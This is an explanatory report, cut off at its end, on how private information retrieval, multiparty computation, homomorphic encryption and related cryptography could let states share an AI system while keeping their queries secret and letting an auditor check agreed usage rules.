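# Cryptographic tools for private but checkable queries to a jointly controlled AI

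## The problem: secret questions to a shared AI, and rules that others must be able to check

A jointly controlled AI is an AI system that several parties own or govern together, so that none of them may decide alone how it is used. These parties, called *members*, can be states, companies or research institutes, and each may put questions to the system. The *host* runs the machines on which the AI computes, and may itself be a member. A *query* is a question sent to the AI, together with any attached documents. The *auditor* checks that the members follow the agreed rules of use, and can be a person, an institution, or a program that all sides have accepted.

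Members of such an arrangement have two conflicting aims. Each wants to keep its own queries secret from the host, the other members and outsiders. Each also wants proof that the others obey the rules, which normally requires looking at what they do. Over the last half-century, cryptographers have built tools that reduce this conflict in some settings. These tools make it possible to compute on data that the computer's owner cannot read, and to prove a fact about a document without showing the document. It is an open question how much of this carries over to a large AI model, how much it would cost, and whom the members would still have to trust.

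### Who would share an AI, and where it would run

The idea comes mostly from states that cannot afford a leading model alone. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that mid-sized economies pool their chips, researchers and data to train a leading model together. By its figures, the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent, so a mid-sized state that wants the best systems has to buy them abroad. The seller's government could then copy the sensitive data the customer exchanges with the model, or degrade or end the service.

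An example of the last occurred in the summer of 2026. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey report in *Access is Not Safety* that on 2 June the American company Anthropic gave European bodies access to Claude Mythos 5, a model with strong abilities in finding and exploiting software flaws. Ten days later the US Department of Commerce ordered the company to block access for all foreign nationals, and lifted the order on 1 July.

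A partnership removes the foreign seller, but someone still has to run the machines. Abecassis and colleagues want a few core facilities, fewer than the number of participating states. If members also use the finished model at these sites, some will have to send their queries to a computer on another member's soil, which brings the worry about copied data back inside the partnership. The memo leaves open whether the partners would license the model, have one central entity run it and give members access, release it openly, or mix these approaches. Of these, a central entity with member access raises the full problem of secret but checkable queries.

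Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* sketches another design, an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the satellite organisation. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do all economically useful human work.) Votes follow equity, of which the United States holds 52 per cent, and major decisions need both a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. Half of the data centres are in the United States and the rest are in other member countries. Each founding member holds a part of the encrypted model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A small founding member would thus share ownership of the project and have real control over the weights, but no control over the staff of the data centre that receives its queries.

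Countries could avoid a foreign host by running the model themselves. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers giving the weights to licensed entities in each participating country, which could adapt the model and offer it domestically. Project Tapestry, a consortium that the AI Alliance (2026) launched in spring 2026 to build a common model, likewise leaves each participant in control of its own data, models and deployment. Queries then need not cross a border, but the rules become harder to check, because a member with its own copy can alter the model and ask it anything without the other members seeing any trace.

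If one of five members hosts the AI without special tools, it can read the other four members' queries and run its own without a record that the others could check.

### Five members, three rules

A fixed example helps to keep costs and failures concrete. Five members, A, B, C, D and E, share one AI, which E hosts. Each member sends 1,000 queries a day. Each query has 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and each answer has 500. Two thousand tokens are about 1,500 English words, so a typical query is a question with a few pages of documents attached. Together the members send 5,000 queries a day, or about one every 17 seconds if spread evenly over 24 hours. That is 10 million tokens in and 2.5 million out each day.

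The members have agreed on three rules:

1. No member may send more than 1,000 queries a day.
2. No query may concern a subject on a forbidden list, which names the making of biological and chemical weapons and attacks on a fellow member's computer networks.
3. Only persons with a security clearance may send queries.

Each rule exists because breaking it harms the other members. A member that exceeds its quota uses machine time that the others have paid for. Abilities like those of Mythos 5 are useful for attack as well as defence, so a member could use the shared system to attack its partners. And one uncleared user can pass the system's abilities to someone outside the agreement.

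The rules differ in how much a checker has to see. Checking the quota requires only a count, and checking the clearance rule requires only a fact about the sender. Only the forbidden list requires a judgement about what the query means, so checking it conflicts directly with keeping the query secret.

Even the clearance rule is harder to apply than it looks. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* reports that a US directive in June 2026 required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. When nobody can check whether users meet such a rule, the operator must either ignore it or cut off all users.

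The members' reasons for secrecy are also practical. Suppose that A's defence ministry sends the configuration of its own network and asks where an intruder could get in. The query describes the network and the answer lists its weak points, and E would like to have either. More routine queries can also reveal secrets, such as a draft negotiating position, a request to translate an intercepted letter, or a question about the effects of an unannounced devaluation.

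### Four guarantees, and how many of them ordinary encryption gives

The members' wishes come down to four separate guarantees.

1. The query stays hidden from everyone except the member who sent it.
2. The answer stays hidden from everyone except that member.
3. The agreed model, unaltered, really produced the answer.
4. The auditor can find every violation of the rules.

These properties are worth distinguishing because a system can have some without the others. If E ran an honest machine that it could not look into, but kept no records, A would have the first three properties and the auditor would have nothing to check. If E published every query with a proof of how the model answered it, the auditor would have everything he needed, but A would have no secrets left. Hiding the query also does not guarantee that the answer is hidden. If E read the answer "your mail server is open to attack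 by the following method", it would learn enough without seeing the question.

Traffic to AI services is commonly encrypted in transit, using the technique behind the padlock in a web browser. A's computer and E's server first agree on a fresh secret key, through an exchange that an eavesdropper can watch without learning the key. A's computer encrypts the query with that key and sends it. E's server decrypts it, feeds the plain text to the model, encrypts the answer and sends it back. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) compares encrypted messaging to a sealed envelope, which lets the post office carry a letter without reading it. Here E is the addressee, so the encryption does not hide the query from E. The paper observes that when an outside party has to compute something from the data, in nearly every case that party must be able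 to see all the inputs.

So the query is protected from the telephone company but not from the host, E. The answer is even less protected, since E's own machine writes it. The third guarantee fails because the certificate behind the padlock ties the connection to E's server but doesn't verify what runs on it. E could substitute a smaller and cheaper model, or one altered to give D slightly worse advice, and D's screen would look the same. Abecassis and colleagues list the manipulation of model behaviour among the dangers of computing on foreign machines, though they add that better hardware security and verification might change their assessment.

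Encryption in transit gives the auditor almost no help in detecting violations. If he taps the line, he can count A's messages and estimate their length, which would almost be enough to check the quota, but he cannot read them. E's own queries never cross that line. E could log everything, but it could also edit the log.

Encrypting the files on E's disks would not solve any of these problems, because a model cannot compute on ordinary ciphertext. The plaintext has to be in E's memory while the model works on it.

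### Structured transparency

Trask and colleagues, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford and at OpenMined, a privacy software group, call a system structurally transparent to the extent that it enforces an agreed standard of who may know what, when they may know it, and what they may do with it. This aim is much older than computers. A secret ballot reveals the count but hides each vote, and a sniffer dog can indicate that a bag is safe without revealing its contents.

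They divide the task into five components and illustrate each with a letter. The last column of the table shows how the components apply to the five members.

| Component | In a letter | In the shared AI |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | The envelope | E computes an answer without learning the query or the answer |
| Output privacy | What the writer leaves out of the letter | Nobody can work out from the auditor's report what a member asked |
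| Input verification | The signature | A query demonstrably comes from a cleared person |
| Output verification | The wax seal | The agreed model and the agreed rule check demonstrably ran |
| Flow governance | A safe with a combination lock | No member can change the model, the quota or the forbidden list alone |

Components and guarantees do not match one to one. Input privacy covers both the hidden query and the hidden answer, because its formal definition includes the inputs, intermediate values and outputs of a computation. The fourth guarantee depends on several components. The auditor needs input verification to catch an uncleared sender, and he needs proof that the rule check ran as agreed before he can trust a verdict on a forbidden subject.

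Output privacy is difficult to combine with enforcement. Its main technical tool, differential privacy, adds calculated noise to a statistic to hide the effect of any single record. That suits a yearly report that about forty queries touched a forbidden subject, but it can't identify the member who sent one of them on Tuesday, as enforcement requires.

Trask and colleagues give three reasons why this conflict is hard to resolve without cryptography, including the copy problem and bundling. The copy problem is that whoever receives information can then use it however they like. Bundling means that a fact can seldom be shared alone. A driving licence shown to prove a person's age also shows their address, and an auditor who checks A's quota from an ordinary log needs one number but receives a thousand queries. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance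 Use Cases* (2023), by Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, applies the framework to AI and adds an edit problem. The party that stores information may change it before passing it on, and the recipient cannot tell. Their example is a model that its keeper altered after the audit.

The usual remedy is a trusted third party, which leads to the remaining problem, one that Trask and colleagues call recursive oversight. The overseer now knows more than anyone else, so someone has to oversee the overseer. In the running example, the overseer would hold the secrets of five states in one place, and every intelligence service would want a source in that office. The office would also need a large staff. A day's queries come to ten million tokens, or about 7.5 million words. At 250 words a minute, they would take 500 hours to read, which is work for more than sixty people, not counting the answers.

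Trask and colleagues hold that cryptography can break this regress. If the tests run on data that stay hidden, an auditor could learn only the result of each agreed test and verify that it ran correctly. The claim is sound in theory, but the paper presents a framework and reports no experiments. They acknowledge that homomorphic encryption (calculation on encrypted data) requires heavy computation even in simple cases, and that secure multiparty computation (calculation split among several computers, none of which sees the inputs) requires a great deal of communication between the computers. The paper offers no evidence on whether a large language model can run under either method.

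Better engineering would not close another gap in the argument, because each test result reveals something about the query. An auditor who may choose his tests freely can ask whether A's query mentions a port, then whether it mentions a northern port, and after twenty such questions he has the substance of it. The list of tests therefore has to be short, fixed in advance and out of the auditor's control. This makes it a matter of flow governance, because somebody must decide which subjects are forbidden, and the members must agree on who that is. Trask and colleagues deliberately leave these questions aside. They cover how to enforce a flow of information and say that its ends depend on the people who design it.

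Bluemke and colleagues come closest to the present case when they discuss AI models that several parties govern together. They count it as an advantage of shared governance that an outside party could learn how and when the model is used. This helps a company that wants to show regulators its good conduct, but a ministry that wants to keep its use of the model secret must prevent it. The nearest practical project they describe, an initiative of Twitter, Microsoft and the governments of the United States, France and New Zealand, was to let outside researchers examine the companies' recommender systems through software that withholds the underlying material. The secrets in that project belonged to the owner of the system, whereas in a jointly controlled AI they belong to the people who ask the questions, and the owners want to see them.

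### Five building blocks

The tools for the four guarantees rest on a handful of cryptographic ideas.

A *hash* is a short code of fixed length that a standard procedure computes from a file of any size. The widely used SHA-256 produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, changing a single comma gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code. So the five members could write the hash of the agreed model's weights on a single line of their treaty, even though the weights themselves may take up hundreds of gigabytes.

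A hash does not hide a value that others can guess. If A publishes the hash of either "yes" or "no", B can hash both words and compare the results. To prevent this, A can publish a *commitment*, which is the hash of the value joined to a long random number. B learns nothing about the value until A reveals it along with the random number. B then repeats the calculation, so A cannot substitute a different value.

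*Secret sharing* splits a value into pieces so that anyone with too few of them learns nothing about it. To share the digit 7 among three holders, one picks two random digits, say 4 and 9, and then a third that makes the sum end in 7. Here the third is 4, since 4 + 9 + 4 = 17. Any two holders together still learn nothing about the shared digit, because the missing piece could be any digit. In Adi Shamir's 1979 scheme, a chosen number of pieces is enough to recover the value, for instance any three out of five, so two holders can lose their pieces or refuse to cooperate without blocking the rest.

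A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose a colour-blind man holds two balls that look identical to him, and a woman claims that one is red and the other green. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or leaves them, and shows them again, and she says whether he swapped them. A bluffer would be right half the time, and would have about a one in a million chance of being right twenty times in a row. After twenty correct answers he can be confident that the balls differ, but he still does not know which one is red. Similarly, Member D could prove that the number inside a commitment is at most 1,000 without revealing the number. The proof would not show that this number is D's true count of queries.

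An *attestation* is a certificate, signed by the hardware, of the code running in an enclave, a protected part of a machine meant to keep its contents out of the operator's reach. Before A sends a query, E's machine returns the hash of the program it has loaded, signed with a key that the chip's maker built in. A compares this hash with the one in the treaty and sends the query only if they match. A now relies on the chip maker and on whoever keeps the list of genuine keys and approved programs. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI at the stage of use, argues that an attestation is only as useful as the authority that verifies it, and that a coalition of states can set up a common authority, whereas a single regulator would have to verify alone. The location of that authority would matter a good deal to the five members, because if it sat in E's capital and answered to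 E's courts, the other four would have to trust E again.

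## Private information retrieval: reading a stored answer without showing which one

Suppose the five members keep an archive of past answers that they do not mind sharing, such as summaries of treaties and technical standards, and E stores it. If A looks up the summary of a fishing treaty on the eve of negotiations, E can tell from the record's number alone what A is preparing. Private information retrieval (PIR) lets a user read one record of a database without the database's operator learning which one. *Lower Bounds for PIR with Preprocessing from Blackbox Cryptography* (Hoover, Persiano and Yeo, 2026) lists caller identification, device enrolment and the detection of leaked passwords as existing industrial uses.

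The simplest way for members to hide which answer they are reading is to download the whole archive. *Private Information Retrieval*, first presented by Chor, Goldreich and colleagues in 1995, showed that no method transfers less data if a single operator holds the archive and the secret must withstand unlimited computing power. Members can transfer less if several operators hold copies of the archive and do not pool what they see, or if the members accept secrecy that depends on a mathematical problem being hard to solve.

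### Two hosts and eight records

Chor and colleagues took the first way. Let B and C each hold a copy of an archive with eight records of a single bit:

| Record | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A wants record 6. It tosses a coin for each of the eight record numbers and lists the numbers whose coins land heads, say 1, 3, 4 and 8. A sends this list to B, and sends C the same list with 6 added if it was missing or removed if it was there. In this example, C receives 1, 3, 4, 6 and 8.

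Each host replies with a single bit, which is 1 if an odd number of the records on its list contain a 1, and 0 otherwise. B's records contain 0, 1, 0 and 0, so B replies 1. C's contain 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, so C replies 0. Every record except number 6 is on both lists or on neither, so it has the same effect on both replies. Since the replies differ, record 6 must contain a 1.

B's list comes from eight coin tosses that A made without regard to the record it wanted. C's list comes from the same tosses with one reversed. A fair toss is still fair after it is reversed, so C is equally likely to receive any of the 256 possible lists, whichever record A wants. The presence of record 6 on C's list gives C no evidence that A wanted it, because C would have received the same list if A had wanted record 2 and the tosses had picked records 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8.

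Longer records work the same way, with one reply bit for each bit of the record. For about a million answers of 4 KiB (some 4,000 characters) each, a list takes 128 KiB and a reply 4 KiB, so one lookup transfers 264 KiB in total. Chor and colleagues also give a two-host scheme for retrieving single bits whose traffic grows only with the cube root of the archive's size.

If B and C compare their lists, the only difference is the record that A wanted. The scheme therefore relies on the non-collusion assumption that B and C do not secretly pool what they hold. Chor and colleagues defend this assumption by comparing the operators to a bank, which has too much to lose from being caught in a fraud. They add that a user whose possible loss outweighs the operators' risk should not rely on it. A defence ministry is very likely such a user, and B and C may be allies with an intelligence-sharing agreement.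 *IVE* (2025), a design for a dedicated PIR chip, objects that operators can also collude through covert channels and that keeping them independent is complicated in practice. Some variants withstand coalitions up to a fixed size, but they need more hosts.

### One host and an encrypted choice

Eyal Kushilevitz and Rafail Ostrovsky showed in 1997 that one host is enough if the member encrypts its choice. Their method needs encryption that lets a computer add encrypted numbers, and multiply them by unencrypted ones, without decrypting them.

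E arranges the eight records in two rows of four, which puts record 6 in the second column. A sends E four ciphertexts, which encrypt 0, 1, 0 and 0. In each row, E multiplies every record by the ciphertext for its column and adds up the results. Three of the four products in each row encrypt zero, so the sum encrypts that row's record in column 2. E returns the two sums, and A decrypts them to get records 2 and 6 and discards record 2. With a million records in a 1,024 by 1,024 square, A sends 1,024 ciphertexts instead of a million.

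For a long time this was too slow to be of much use. Henzinger, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *One Server for the Price of Two*, found that the host can do most of the work before anyone asks. Their scheme, SimplePIR, encrypts the list of zeros and the single one, *u*, as

*c* = *M·s* + *e* + *k·u*

where *M* is a public table of random numbers, *s* is A's secret key, *e* is a list of small random errors and *k* is a large fixed number. Without *s*, the result looks random to E. To tell it from random numbers E would have to solve the "learning with errors" problem, for which nobody knows a fast method. E multiplies the archive *D* by *c* and returns

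*D·c* = (*D·M*)·*s* + *D·e* + *k*·(*D·u*).

The last term contains the column that A wants. A subtracts the first term, then rounds to remove the second, which is small. A needs the product *D·M* to subtract the first term. Henzinger and colleagues call this product the hint. It is the same for every member and every lookup, so E calculates it once. Each lookup then takes less than one multiplication and one addition per byte of the archive.

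SimplePIR reads 10 GB of archive per second on one processor core, which is 81 per cent of the speed at which the test machine could read its memory. The fastest earlier single-host scheme reached 259 MB per second on small records. SimplePIR's drawback is traffic. For a 1 GB archive, a member first downloads a 121 MB hint, and each lookup then transfers 242 KB. The hint changes whenever the archive does.

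E's machine must read the whole archive for every lookup, because skipping a record would reveal that A did not want it. A member can reduce this work by preparing notes in advance. With *s* bits of notes on an archive of *n* bits, known schemes reduce the traffic and the work per lookup to roughly *n*/*s*. Hoover and colleagues proved that schemes which use cryptography only as a ready-made component cannot reduce both the traffic and the host's cryptographic work below that level, at least if the host prepares the archive without cryptography. Making the notes also takes a lot of work. In one well-known scheme, the member streams the entire archive through its own computer to make them.

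### One lookup among a million answers

A 500-token answer fits in 4 KiB. If the members agreed to share every answer, 5,000 queries a day would fill an archive of 1,048,576 answers, or 4 GiB, in about seven months.

In *VIPIR*, Kim, Gouert and colleagues (2026) built a system for graphics processors (GPUs) and timed it on an archive of this shape. The system arranges the answers in 256 rows of 4,096. Suppose A wants the answer in row 170, column 3,680.

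1. A sends 4,096 encrypted numbers, all zeros except for a one at position 3,680. They take 16 KiB. A further ciphertext of 96 KiB contains, among other things, the row number in binary.
2. E multiplies the archive by the encrypted numbers. This leaves 256 encrypted answers, one from each row, which E packs into a more compact form.
3. E halves the set eight times. Each halving uses one encrypted binary digit of the row number, and E cannot tell which half survives.
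4. E returns the last remaining answer in 32 KiB, and A decrypts it.

The exchange transfers 144 KiB, 36 times the size of the answer, and occupies one Nvidia H100 GPU for 10.6 milliseconds. A also has to deposit 6.09 MiB of keys with E, but only once. If all 5,000 daily queries were lookups, they would keep the GPU busy for 53 seconds a day.

For comparison, Kim and colleagues ran two older schemes on an ordinary processor, one from *YPIR* (Menon and Wu, 2024) and one from *InsPIRe* (Mahdavi, Patel and colleagues, 2025). Both work without a hint.

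| Scheme, on a 4 GiB archive | Host's time | Traffic per lookup | Record size | Keys left with the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YPIR, processor | 0.88 s | 1.28 MiB | 64 KiB | none |
| InsPIRe, processor | 6.9 s | 292 KiB | 4 KiB | none |
| VIPIR, one GPU | 0.011 s | 144 KiB | 4 KiB | 6.09 MiB |

The gap is real but depends a good deal on the settings. On a 1 GB archive, Kim and colleagues measured 4.7 seconds for InsPIRe with 4 KiB records, whereas *High-Throughput Private Information Retrieval with on-CPU Accelerators* (Kim, 2026) reports 0.3 seconds for the same scheme with 32 KB records.

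A GPU isn't necessary either. Kim's own system, AltoPIR, uses the matrix units in recent server processors. On a 1 GB archive, it answers a lookup in 13.9 milliseconds on 16 cores, with 304 KB of traffic and no client keys stored on the server. When many requests are waiting, it can answer up to 128 of them in one pass over the archive, reaching 2,013 lookups a second. Rebuilding its prepared data for an 8 GB archive takes 89 seconds, so E could add each day's answers overnight.

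For an archive of this size, though, downloading the whole archive is a practical alternative to PIR. About 29,000 lookups at 144 KiB each add up to 4 GiB, which a member making 1,000 lookups a day would reach within a month. That member could instead download the archive and read it privately. PIR is worth having when the archive runs to terabytes, or when the members do not want each of them to have a full copy. The second case requires an additional safeguard, because ordinary PIR does not protect the archive from its readers.

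### Why a lookup cannot replace the model

The host only adds up stored records, each multiplied by a hidden weight that is zero for every record but one. A question that nobody has asked before has no stored record, so the sum cannot return an answer to it.

A model could in principle be written as a table with a row for every possible query and its answer, but the table would be far too large for PIR. Chor and colleagues distinguish PIR from computing a function on a hidden input for this reason, since the table for such a function grows exponentially with the length of the input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10 to the power of 10,000 different queries of 2,000 tokens. The work PIR requires grows with the size of the table, so no improvement in hardware will make this work. Answering a new question requires computing on the hidden query itself, which takes far more computation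 than privately looking up a stored answer.

### Finding a record by its meaning

A has to know the number of the record it wants, and it usually does not when the archive is free text. Search by meaning solves this problem with *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a small model assigns to texts so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists.

Kim tested this on 21 million passages from Wikipedia, in 262,144 clusters of similar passages. The member's computer finds the cluster closest to the question, fetches it by PIR, and picks the five best passages from it. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, then uses them to write the answer. When 64 questions arrived at once, the first word appeared after 1.1 seconds. Retrieval alone took over 13 seconds with the older schemes. This kind of search can miss a relevant passage in a neighbouring cluster.

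In Tiptoe, a private web search engine from 2023, the member sends an encrypted embedding of its query, and the server scores documents against it without decrypting it. At the settings Kim and colleagues used, the method for compressing the replies would require the member to send 120 MiB of ciphertexts, which they replaced with a single 96 KiB ciphertext and the reusable keys. South's 2025 MIT doctoral thesis, *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems*, instead uses secure multiparty computation and enclaves for private retrieval for language models. He wants document collections that their owners can update and auditors can verify. Multiparty computation again requires assuming that the parties do not collude, and enclaves require trusting the maker of the chip.

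If A fetches passages privately but then attaches them to a query that E can read, E learns both the passages and the question. Private search therefore helps when A reads the passages itself or gives them to its own small model. If A sends them to the large shared model running at E, they stay private only if the computation also hides them from E.

### What the other members can check

If E returns a false record, A cannot tell from the ciphertext. The speeds above do not cover this case, because Kim assumes an "honest but curious" server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn from it.

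To make changes to the answers detectable, E hashes every answer, then hashes the resulting codes in pairs, and keeps pairing and hashing until one code is left, which all five members write down. Each answer is stored with the twenty codes needed to recompute that final code from it, which add 640 bytes. If E alters an answer, the recomputed code no longer matches the one the members wrote down.

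E can still attack by falsifying only the summary of the fishing treaty and waiting to see whether A complains. If A does, E learns that A was reading that summary. *Authenticated PIR* prevents this. In one construction, every record leaves a trace in the reply, and A can cancel these traces only if the whole archive matches the agreed fingerprint. A change anywhere makes the check fail whichever record A requested, so a complaint reveals nothing about A's choice. A successful check shows only that the record is the one the members agreed to store, not that the agreed model wrote it.

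The quota is easy to enforce if the members accept that E sees how often each of them makes a lookup, since PIR hides only which answer they read. If that count is sensitive (a burst of lookups on the night before a summit might be), E can enforce the quota with anonymous tokens instead. Every day an issuer signs 1,000 tokens for each member, without seeing what it signs. Each lookup uses one token, and E checks the signature and refuses any token that has already been used.

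An example with small numbers shows how an issuer can sign a token without seeing it. The issuer signs a number by raising it to the seventh power and keeping the remainder after division by 33. Anyone can check the signature by cubing it and dividing by 33 again, which leaves the original number as the remainder. The exponent 7 is secret, and with numbers of realistic length nobody can work it out from the public values. A's token is 5. A picks a random factor, 2, and multiplies 5 by the cube of 2 to get 40, which leaves a remainder of 7. The issuer sees only this 7, signs it and returns 28. A divides 28 by 2 to get 14. This is a valid signature on 5, because the cube of 14 is 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5.

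Tokens limit the total number of lookups but do not show that a cleared person made them, because a member can pass them on. They are also useless if E recognises the caller by other means, such as a network address or the 6 MiB of keys that VIPIR leaves with the host. For this reason, the Ethereum Foundation's *Private Information Retrieval for Ethereum State*, a plan for private access to blockchain records, requires that for the data that change most often, neither side stores anything between lookups. AltoPIR and InsPIRe meet that condition.

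The rule on forbidden subjects is easy to apply to an archive because the auditor can read every answer before it goes in, and then does not need to know who reads what.

Restricting some records to certain members is harder, because E cannot refuse a request for a record it cannot identify. Some schemes also return more than the member asked for. In SimplePIR, a lookup returns a whole column, which in a 4 GiB archive holds about sixteen 4 KiB answers. *Symmetric* PIR limits each lookup to one record but does not restrict which one. Hoover and colleagues give a version that needs only light cryptography during lookups, after a heavier preparation. The members could split the archive by access level and run PIR within each part, but E would then see which part a member used. A finer rule would require the member to prove that its encrypted choice points to a permitted record, without revealing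 the record. PIR alone does not provide such a proof.

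## Computing on queries that no single computer can read: multiparty computation and homomorphic encryption

A member can ask the model a new question in secret using secure multiparty computation (MPC) or homomorphic encryption. In MPC, several computers each work on a share of the query, while in homomorphic encryption one computer works on the encrypted query. A language model mostly performs additions and multiplications, with a few other functions in between, and those other functions cause much of the difficulty under both methods.

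### Multiplying two numbers that nobody can see

Suppose B and C each run a computer, and A wants them to multiply 3, a number from its query, by 2, a number from the model. As in the earlier secret-sharing example, only the last digit of a result counts. A splits the 3 into 8 and 5, since 8 + 5 = 13, and sends 8 to B and 5 to C. The members had already split the model's 2 the same way when they installed the model, into 9 for B and 3 for C.

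The computers can add the two numbers, 3 and 2, without communicating. B adds its shares to get 17 and keeps only the last digit, 7. C adds its shares and gets 8. Adding 7 and 8 gives 15, whose last digit, 5, is the correct sum.

Multiplying is harder because the product includes terms such as B's 8 times C's 3, which neither computer can work out alone. Donald Beaver found a way round this in 1991. Before the query arrives, someone picks two random digits *r* and *s*, works out the last digit *t* of their product, and gives B and C each a share of all three digits. Cryptographers call the three digits a Beaver triple.

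| | Value | B's share | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number from the query, *x* | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Number from the model, *y* | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Random digit *r* | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Random digit *s* | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Their product *t* (28) | 8 | 6 | 2 |

1. Each computer subtracts its share of *r* from its share of *x* and tells the other the result. B gets 7 and C gets 2, so both now know that *u* = *x* − *r* is 9. (3 − 4 is −1, and one step below 0 is 9.)
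2. They do the same with *y* and *s*. B gets 4 and C gets 1, so *v* = *y* − *s* is 5.
3. Since *x* = *r* + *u* and *y* = *s* + *v*, the product *xy* equals *t* + *u·s* + *v·r* + *u·v*. B works this out with its own shares: 6 + 9×5 + 5×1 + 9×5 = 101, and keeps the 1. C does so too, but leaves out the last term, which must count only once: 2 + 9×2 + 5×3 = 35, and keeps the 5.
4. The two results are shares of the product, because 1 + 5 = 6.

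B and C know that *u* is 9 and *v* is 5. They have learned nothing about the query, because *r* was a random digit, so *u* was equally likely to be 9 whatever *x* was. Each triple gives this protection only once. If they used the same *r* to hide another number from A's query, the difference between the two published values would be the difference between the two secret numbers.

A dealer who hands out the triples knows *r* and *s*, and needs only *u* and *v* from B or C to recover both secrets. The members therefore either find a dealer who will not collude with B or C, or have B and C generate the triples together with heavier cryptography, so that nobody ever knows a whole triple.

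### Why matrices are cheap and softmax is not

Most of the arithmetic in a language model consists of multiplying a large matrix of weights by the list of numbers that represents a token. Multiplying by a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns takes 16.8 million multiplications per token, and using a separate triple for each would create an enormous amount of traffic. Instead, a triple can consist of a random matrix, a random list and their product. B and C then publish the masked weights once and reuse them until the model changes. For each token they publish only the 4,096 masked numbers of the list, or 32 KiB from each side at eight bytes a number. If both computers may know the weights, they exchange nothing in this step, since each can multiply its share of the list by the weights directly.

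Softmax, which converts a row of scores into positive fractions that add up to one, requires exponentials and a division. Other steps require comparing two numbers. Sums and products of shares do not give these results directly. B cannot even tell from its own share whether a hidden digit is at least 5, because its 8 makes a 3 when combined with C's 5 but would make a 9 when combined with a 1.

*Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) compares two ways around this problem. In the older one, which I will call bit conversion, the computers turn their shares of a number into shares of each of its binary digits. They then work through the digits and carries, exchanging messages at many of the steps.

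The newer one is function secret sharing. Suppose a dealer prepares a table that answers "is the number at least 5?" for each of the ten digits. He shifts the table by a random amount, say 6 places, and splits every entry into two random-looking digits, one for B and one for C. When the hidden number 3 arrives, the computers publish 3 + 6 = 9 (each holds a share of the 6), and each looks up its own entry in row 9. B finds 4 and C finds 6, which sum to 10 and so give 0, meaning no. This takes a single exchange. For numbers of realistic length the table would be too big to store, so the dealer sends each computer a key from which it can calculate its own entry in any row. Each key works only once.

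The number of exchanges matters because messages take time to travel. Huang and colleagues tested both methods on BERT-Base, a model with 110 million parameters that reads text but does not write any, with inputs of 128 tokens. With a 50 GB per second connection and a round trip of 0.02 milliseconds, as in a single building, bit conversion took 5.2 seconds, not counting preparation. With a round trip of 70 milliseconds and the same bandwidth, it took 182 seconds. The added time corresponds to about 2,500 consecutive round trips. Function secret sharing went from 1.3 to 33 seconds, which corresponds to about 450 round trips.

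### What MPC costs in time, energy and money

The table shows how long Huang and colleagues' systems took to process one BERT-Base input. The times include preparing triples and keys, except for the figures in brackets. They used an optimised version of CrypTen, an open MPC library, for bit conversion and the SIGMA system for function secret sharing.

| Connection between the computers | Bit conversion | Function secret sharing | Homomorphic encryption |
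|---|---|---|---|
| Same building, 1 GB/s | 9.1 s (8.2) | 24 s (2.3) | 149 s |
| Long distance, 70 MB/s | 243 s (232) | 301 s (47) | 149 s |
| Long distance, 1 GB/s | 187 s (186) | 55 s (34) | 149 s |
| Long distance, 50 GB/s | 183 s (182) | 38 s (33) | 149 s |

The homomorphic figure does not depend on the network, since one computer does all the work. It is partly an estimate, because the largest layer did not fit in the memory of the test GPU.

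The bracketed figures favour SIGMA, and earlier work on function secret sharing commonly reported only those. The keys account for the rest. On the slow line, preparation took 254 seconds, nearly all of it spent sending about 17 GB of keys to the two computers. These keys are enough for one input of 128 tokens. A query in the running example has 2,000 tokens, and Huang and colleagues found that the size of the keys grows at least in proportion to the input's length. For 5,000 queries a day, the members would then have to send about 1.3 million GB of keys every day, or 15 GB every second, for a model that is tiny by current standards. At the 2 cents per GB that Huang and colleagues take from Amazon's price list, this would cost about $27,000 a day.

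Data transfer charges make up most of the monetary cost of both forms of MPC, and bit conversion is often cheaper than function secret sharing because it moves less data. Homomorphic encryption has a steady and fairly low monetary cost, nearly all of it for computing time. The methods rank differently on energy, with bit conversion using the least and homomorphic encryption using the most in nearly every setting because it keeps the GPU busy throughout. For the smaller models, processors waiting for messages used up to almost half of the energy in bit conversion.

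Processing many queries at once spreads the waiting time across them. On the fastest long-distance line, bit conversion handled 51 times as many BERT-Base inputs per second in batches of 128 as it did one at a time. But the five members send a query every 17 seconds, so a batch of 128 takes 37 minutes to fill. That delay is acceptable for translating an archive of intercepted letters overnight but much less so during negotiations.

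Larger models have run under MPC too. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists PUMA among the earlier systems. PUMA ran LLaMA-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, in five minutes, according to the title of its paper. Help Net Security's *Researchers build an encrypted routing layer for private AI inference* reports that MPC generally raises a mid-sized model's response time from under one second to more than 60. The article also describes SecureRouter, a University of Central Florida system that computes on the shares to send easy queries to a small model and hard ones to a larger model. It cut the time by an average factor of 1.95 on five language tasks, but lost some accuracy on one task about grammar. The largest model in its pool has about 340 million parameters, so even with routing these systems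 are far from running a model that a coalition of states would want to build.

### A faster protocol for published weights

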